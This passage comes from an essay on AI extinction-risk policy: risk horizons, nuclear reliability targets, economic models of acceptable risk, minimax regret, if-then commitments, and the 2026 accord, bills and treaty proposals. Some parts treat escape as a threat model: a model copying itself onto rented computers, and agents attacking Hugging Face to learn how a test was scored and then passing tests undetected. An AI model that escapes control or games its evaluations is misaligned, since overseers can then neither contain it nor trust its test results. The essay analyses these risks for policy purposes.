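An official who applied the older British test today would leave this risk out, although the chance of disaster over the next fifty years is about one in three. Officials who repeated the assessment regularly would notice the risk after about ten years and still have about forty before it reached 10% a year. But if the risk doubled every six months, they would have less than seven years. A short horizon is therefore most dangerous when a risk grows faster than people can prepare for it. Regular reassessment helps only if somebody can measure the growth, which nobody can yet do for extinction from AI.

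Looking further ahead can change which risks seem most important. In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, Boyd and Wilson use a sample set of risks to show that the ranking also depends on the discount rate, the choice of scenarios and the decision rule. In a forum post, they report that the five national risk assessments they examined included few if any of the largest global risks. Norway's mentions that a volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but doesn't discuss what that would do to the world. Boyd and Wilson's simple estimates give several of the missing risks a higher expected cost per year than all typical natural hazards combined. That comparison depends on probabilities, which are harder to defend for AI than for volcanoes.

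A 2022 US law set a longer period, requiring the government to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years. RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Looking thirty years ahead allows a government to consider a risk such as AI, but doesn't establish how probable it is.

Governments can prepare badly even for the threat they rank highest. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the plans didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. They propose that governments start from what they would need to be able to do in a crisis. If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, who would detect it, which agency would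 take charge, and could that agency legally shut the computers down? Officials can answer those questions without estimating how likely such an escape is.

Mengesha and his co-authors assessed government capabilities for four kinds of AI crisis. They listed 65 capabilities and rated 13 of them across a range of scenarios, without giving the scenarios probabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. They call the result tentative because their own small team did the ratings and nobody rated a capability more than twice.

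The method still relies partly on judgments about likelihood, because somebody has to choose the scenarios. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios in an American planning set concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this problem by covering every combination of certain features, such as whether the harm is intended. Their approach is most useful for finding gaps that would be cheap to fill, since a government would still want to know how often it might need something expensive before paying for it.

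### Limits for nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulation is the obvious model for setting a maximum acceptable risk for AI. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people near a plant already face. It later set a working target that each reactor's chance of serious core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 a year.

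Engineers check a design against that target by multiplying probabilities along each path to an accident. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in twenty years. If its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore power in time in one such case in ten, the yearly chance of damage by this path is

$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{200{,}000}.$$

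These inputs are illustrative, but engineers have years of records on real generators, pumps and power cuts. Carlsmith's six steps have the same structure but are not based on such records.

Nuclear estimates weren't very reliable at first. In 1975 a major American study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers found that it greatly understated the uncertainty, and the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. Worldwide, the cores of five large commercial reactors have melted or been destroyed in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This record lets people compare the calculations with experience, but it doesn't prove the American target wrong, because many of those reactors had older designs or operated under weaker rules.

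A limit on extinction risk would have to be much stricter than a limit on damage to a reactor core, and nobody could check it the same way. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 a year would take about 300,000 independent years without an accident, because a risk of exactly that size would have about a 5% chance of causing none in that time. Nuclear engineers avoid waiting that long by testing components separately. Running a thousand copies of an AI model for a year wouldn't provide a thousand independent years of evidence, because the copies may all share the same flaw, and developers would probably replace the model before the test had shown much.

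The governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended in 2024 that AI companies set limits on risk but use them mainly to choose capability thresholds. A company might decide, for example, that it needs stronger security before it releases a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It can test for that ability more directly than it can estimate how many deaths would result.

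Capability thresholds are easier to use, but they don't fully solve the problem of the missing probability, because a regulator still has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to require stronger protection and how much protection is enough. Mengesha and colleagues also note that AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

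### Where AI differs

Scientists and governments took early precautions in all these cases while still uncertain about the danger. Only the asteroid and nuclear experts relied on calculated probabilities of the accident itself, and both had measurements to base them on. Others relied on a plausible mechanism, or limited a part of the risk that they could estimate. Politicians who say they can't consider extinction from AI until somebody proves its probability are therefore asking for proof that governments have not always required.

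But most of these precautions were cheap, and few people had much to lose from them. Nobody profits from an asteroid, and the scientists who gave up mirror bacteria could turn to other work. Companies and investors, however, hope to earn enormous sums from superintelligence. The companies also have much of the evidence about what their systems can do, whereas anyone with a good enough telescope could look for the asteroid 2024 YR4.

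Caution could also harm the public by preventing cures and letting rival countries get ahead. Carnegie notes that nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage, while mirror bacteria appear to lack substantial benefits. AI is more like nuclear weapons in this respect.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for regulating a dangerous industry that makes money and provides something people want. American reactor operators must persuade the regulator that a plant is safe before they get a licence to start it. An American company needs no such licence to train a more powerful AI model. The nuclear case supports making companies show that their systems are safe, but it doesn't settle how strict a government should be when nobody can calculate the risk.

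## Which policies are justified at which probability

The *Statement on AI Risk* called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but didn't say what governments should do. A government that agreed could spend more on safety research, monitor AI companies, make power grids and hospitals more resilient to attack, require companies to pass a test before they build more capable systems, or halt the development of more powerful AI altogether. These policies differ enormously in cost, so they are worthwhile at different probabilities of extinction. Justifying a halt takes a much higher probability than justifying safety research, because a halt also gives up whatever more powerful AI would have done for people.

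### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. He assumes they can refuse the technology, unlike in his model of safety spending, where they face the danger whatever they decide.

He explains the simplest case in a working paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). People can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a chance $\delta$ of killing everyone in each year that it runs. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an American consumes in a year. With $v$ for that ratio and $g$ for the growth rate, people should keep the AI running as long as

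$$\delta v < g.$$

At a risk of 1% a year, the left side is 6%, which is less than the 10% growth, so the AI is worth running. At 2%, the left side is 12%, which is more than the growth, so people should never switch it on.

The ratio $v$ rises as people get richer, because another dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on $\gamma$, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same satisfaction however rich they already are. If it is 2 or more, satisfaction approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

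With a risk of 1% a year and $\gamma = 1$, people should run the AI for 40 years. If they survived, they would be 55 times richer, but they would have taken a one in three chance of extinction. With $\gamma = 2$, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk. Economists commonly use both values, and the choice between them matters as much here as the choice between a 1% and a 2% risk.

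In a second model, people decide once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk comes at that moment. Jones calculates the highest risk they should accept.

| Curvature of utility ($\gamma$) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

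When the satisfaction people get from wealth has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because that limit doesn't apply to them. People in the model have a 1% chance of dying each year, and Jones discounts the future by a further 1% a year, so the future is worth $1/0.02 = 50$ years of life. Halving the death rate raises that to $1/0.015$, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as 50 years for certain, so people should accept up to a 25% risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives, even if they gain no wealth.

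Someone who accepts Hinton's 10% to 20% and takes $\gamma$ to be 2 should therefore refuse an AI that only makes people rich, but accept one that also doubles their life expectancy. So a high extinction estimate alone isn't enough to decide whether to build superintelligence.

The figures for longer lives rest on assumptions that favor AI, though. In the model, everyone can expect another hundred years without AI and two hundred with it, whatever their age, and the death rate falls as soon as they adopt it. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that accounting for their view could lower the acceptable risk.

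The second model's more important omission is the option to wait, since people in it must adopt AI now or never. If they could wait until AI was safer, they might get most of the benefit at much less risk. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds this option to the first model. It assumes that AI brings 30% growth at a risk of 1% a year, and that a six-month pause would lower the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%.

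In most of the cases tested, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays growth. It helps only if utility has little curvature and either people discount the future lightly or the yearly risk falls all the way to 0.9%. This is probably because people with such preferences would run the AI for decades, and so gain more from making each year safer. The author later found an error in the code for longer pauses, and in the corrected version pausing helps in some additional cases. All of these results depend on assumed figures for how much a pause would reduce the risk.

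### Three policies compared

This example, with invented policies and effects, shows how the best policy can change with the probability of extinction, $p$. If each life is valued at $10 million and GDP is $85,000 per person, the population's lives are together worth about 118 years of GDP, so doing nothing has an expected cost of $118p$ years of GDP. "Monitoring", which includes both monitoring and resilience measures, costs 0.03 years of GDP, or about $900 billion in the United States. A pause costs one year of GDP.

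| Policy | Price, in years of GDP | Share of the risk it removes | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | none | $118p$ |
| Monitoring | 0.03 | a tenth | $106.2p + 0.03$ |
| Pause | 1 | half | $59p + 1$ |

Monitoring saves $11.8p$ compared with doing nothing and costs 0.03, so it is worth it when $p$ is above $0.03/11.8$, or about 0.25%. A pause saves a further $47.2p$ and costs 0.97 more, so it becomes the best policy when $p$ is above about 2.1%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 would justify monitoring, and Hubinger's 10% would justify a pause.

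These thresholds depend as much on the invented effects as on the price. If companies in other countries carried on and the pause removed only a fifth of the risk, the pause would beat monitoring only at probabilities above 8.2%. If it removed only a tenth, it would never beat monitoring, which would achieve the same reduction for much less. If the pause increased the risk, it would not be justified at any probability.

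### Minimax regret

A government that has no probability to put into the table could try minimax regret. The regret of a policy is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best policy, given the true risk. The government would choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Policy | Regret if the risk is 0.01% | If it is 1% | If it is 2% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
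| Do nothing | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 4.90 |
| Monitoring | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Pause | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 |

Suppose the government thinks the risk of extinction could be 0.01%, 1% or 10%. Doing nothing could cost up to 4.90 years of GDP more than the best policy, monitoring up to 3.75 and a pause up to 0.99, so it should pause. If it decides that the risk is at most 2%, monitoring could cost at most 0.03 years of GDP more than the best policy, so it should monitor instead.

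Under minimax regret, the choice changes to a pause when the highest risk the government accepts as possible passes about 4.2%, however unlikely that risk is to be the true one. A forecaster could therefore get the government to pause by persuading it that 10% is barely possible, even if everybody thought 0.01% far more likely. Officials would still have to argue about whether to include 10%, and the result would effectively decide the policy, although minimax regret was supposed to make it unnecessary to agree on a probability.

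### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the argument about 10% by asking governments to adopt policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Monitoring in the example fails this test if only its effect on extinction risk counts, because at a risk of 0.01% it costs 0.03 years of GDP and saves only about 0.001. To pass, it would have to prevent enough ordinary harm, such as fraud and cyber attacks, to cover its cost.

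In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed policies for resilience, meaning steps taken now to help society cope with shocks it can't predict. They would have governments fund research on AI's risks, hire more technical experts, require reports of accidents and protect whistleblowers. They would also encourage defenders to use AI, for example to find flaws in software before attackers do, and strengthen institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press.

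The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, belongs at this end of the scale. (Trump told officials that day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title doesn't mean the accord covers only machines smarter than people.) It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promise to monitor their models for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. At each company, an internal team and an outside auditor will check the monitoring, and a board committee will review their reports.

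On 3 December the companies agreed to appoint the internal teams and auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then.

Somebody who thought AI could not cause extinction could still support these measures, because they might also prevent an ordinary cyber attack. If the audits cost $1 billion a year for ten years, they would pay for themselves by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.0003 percentage points, even with no other benefit. They might not achieve even that. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", but only a company's own board can make the company fix what an auditor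 finds.

The obvious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their test covers only the lowest of the disputed probabilities, while a robust policy has to do acceptably across the whole range. If the risk is 10%, the monitoring in the example still leaves a 9% chance that everyone dies, or 720 million expected deaths. Few people would call that acceptable if a better policy were available.

Some policies can't be justified at both ends of the range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models and more competition among AI developers, which they think would make an economy built on normal AI more resilient. They admit that the same policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also say limiting AI development to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would create other dangers. A government can't decide whether to allow open models without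 judging which of these dangers is more likely or worse, and a rule about negligible risks doesn't help it make that judgment.

Planning by capability has a similar problem. Mengesha and colleagues studied what governments would need to be able to do in an AI crisis, and compared several rules for choosing which capabilities to build first. Their "no-regret" rule, which favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing serious harm, ranked mobilising institutions first. But when they counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis outright without causing serious harm, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios. The ability to contain AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, more than any other capability.

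A government that prepares only what is useful in most futures may lack what it needs in the worst one. Some of the loss-of-control scenarios called for 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitute for any of the 12, so missing even one could make the whole response fail. These tentative ratings suggest that governments should add some preparations for the worst cases to the measures that are useful in most futures.

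### Limits that depend on a test

Governments can also avoid choosing between monitoring and a pause by deciding in advance what would make them pause. In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to take a particular measure if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise to stop training a model if it can copy itself to other computers and the company can't reliably prevent it. Companies and governments can make these commitments without forecasting whether or when a model will develop the ability.

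The example above shows how much this could be worth. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the technology is dangerous, with a 10% risk of extinction, and that otherwise it is harmless. The average risk is then 1%, at which monitoring is the best of the three policies and has an expected cost of 1.09 years of GDP. If monitoring also revealed whether the technology was dangerous, the government could pause only when it was. Ignoring the tenth of the risk that monitoring removes by itself, the expected cost would be

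$$0.03 + 0.1 \times (5.9 + 1) = 0.72.$$

With a perfect test, conditional limits would be the best policy at any average risk above about 0.06%, but real tests are worse. If the test missed half of the dangerous cases and gave a false alarm in a tenth of the harmless ones, the cost at an average risk of 1% would be 1.06, barely better than monitoring alone, and conditional limits would be the best policy only at an average risk above about 0.7%. If the tests are good, conditional limits are therefore justified at a much lower probability than an immediate pause.

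Tests may become less reliable as AI gets more capable. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how a test was scored, and a system that could do this undetected might pass any test. Mengesha and colleagues raise the separate problem that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary promises, and they want governments to check and enforce companies' commitments.

Several proposals made in 2026 are of this kind. In June Amodei called for governments to test the most advanced models as they test cars, aeroplanes and drugs. If models don't meet high safety standards, he wrote, "their release should be blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Regulators don't need to think a new drug will probably kill people before they insist on a trial, and Amodei's proposal doesn't presuppose a high probability of extinction either.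 But it applies to the release of a model, which would be too late to prevent the damage from a system that escaped during training.

In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), a group of state lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws asked AI companies to agree on how fast to advance. The lawmakers wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They want the companies to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. They gave no probability, but they asked for more than Amodei did, because companies would have to slow down before any particular model had failed a test. They must think the risk is large enough to justify delaying AI's benefits, perhaps a percent or more if the delay is long and expensive.

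OpenAI moved towards such an agreement on 30 November, when it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building anything more powerful, and the limits would rise as safeguards improved, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

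OpenAI suggests comparing models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Different companies can measure perplexity in the same way. But it measures general skill, and a model that predicts text slightly better isn't necessarily more dangerous, so judging a model's danger would depend heavily on the other tests.

OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and said it wanted common rules because rivals that didn't pause could gain ground. So far this is one company's proposal, and if its rivals refuse, OpenAI will be under pressure to loosen its own limits.

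### What would justify a halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) state most clearly what probability their proposal relies on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a treaty against building superintelligence and write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about AI. They think developers are unlikely to learn to align superintelligence in time, and they would halt progress towards it until alignment is solved, possibly for decades.

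Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training an AI with more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Training with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither. Several existing models used more than the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times as much. People could keep using existing AI, but companies couldn't train another model with that much computation.

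Countries would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, since better methods would let developers do more with the same computation. Inspectors would locate specialised chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% risk would be inconsistent with how society treats other dangers. They say the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. That is a good argument for strict precautions, but it doesn't by itself justify a halt. Most governments that regulate reactors still allow companies to run them, because they judge that the electricity is worth the small remaining risk.

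Whether a 10% risk justifies a halt depends on what the halt costs and how much of the risk it removes. Suppose it lasts thirty years and lowers GDP by a tenth throughout, for a total cost of three years of GDP. If it removes nine-tenths of the risk, it is better than the monitoring in the example at any risk above about 3%. Now suppose, as before, that superintelligence would have prevented a tenth of all deaths. The delay then leads to another 180 million deaths, valued at 2.7 years of GDP, and the threshold rises to about 6%. If the halt also removes only half of the risk, the threshold is about 12%. On these invented figures, a 10% risk would justify a treaty that removed nine-tenths of the risk, but not one that removed half.

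Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted AI development alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They admit that the political will for the treaty they propose doesn't exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. They also warn that chips may spread and new ways of building AI may make a halt harder to verify, so governments that wait for a clear warning may no longer be able to enforce a halt. This is a good reason to start tracking chips now, which costs much less than a halt and would be worthwhile at a much lower probability of extinction.

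Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on who may develop AI could increase the danger. If a few companies supply the models that everyone uses, a flaw in one model can affect thousands of products at once, and fewer outsiders can find it. This is a strong objection to licensing only a few companies to build the most powerful systems. It is a weaker objection to the treaty, which would stop those companies too, but the treaty would concentrate power in the governments that enforce it. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more.

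Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would start with American law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place. The pause would generally cover systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, ten times the treaty's limit, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

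When Sanders announced his bill to ban artificial superintelligence, he argued from company leaders' own admissions that they might lose control of what they were building, rather than starting from a probability (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Some of his supporters give a stronger reason. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Anyone who agrees with Scholz would accept a very expensive ban if it worked.

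The bill makes it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and its value depends heavily on whether that effort succeeds. A ban that only handed the lead to another country might barely reduce the risk, and then even a probability of 50% wouldn't justify it. The ban could also be more restrictive than its name suggests, because the definition in the sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that the company's newest model might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, so the ban might apply to systems only slightly more capable than those companies sell today.

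The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, where both versions went to committees. The Trump administration has ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing new models. Sanders said in a later speech that he would revive the bill when the new Congress convened in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

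A permanent ban needs a stronger justification than the treaty, which would end once people had learned to build superintelligence safely. Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, which leaves out waiting but fits a permanent ban quite well. By his figures for $\gamma = 2$, a permanent ban makes sense only if the risk will never fall below about 5%, or below 29% if AI would also double life expectancy. Hubinger's 10% estimate covers the next decade, and the risk could be much lower after thirty years of safety research. A later Congress could repeal the ban if that happened, but it would have to trust the research.
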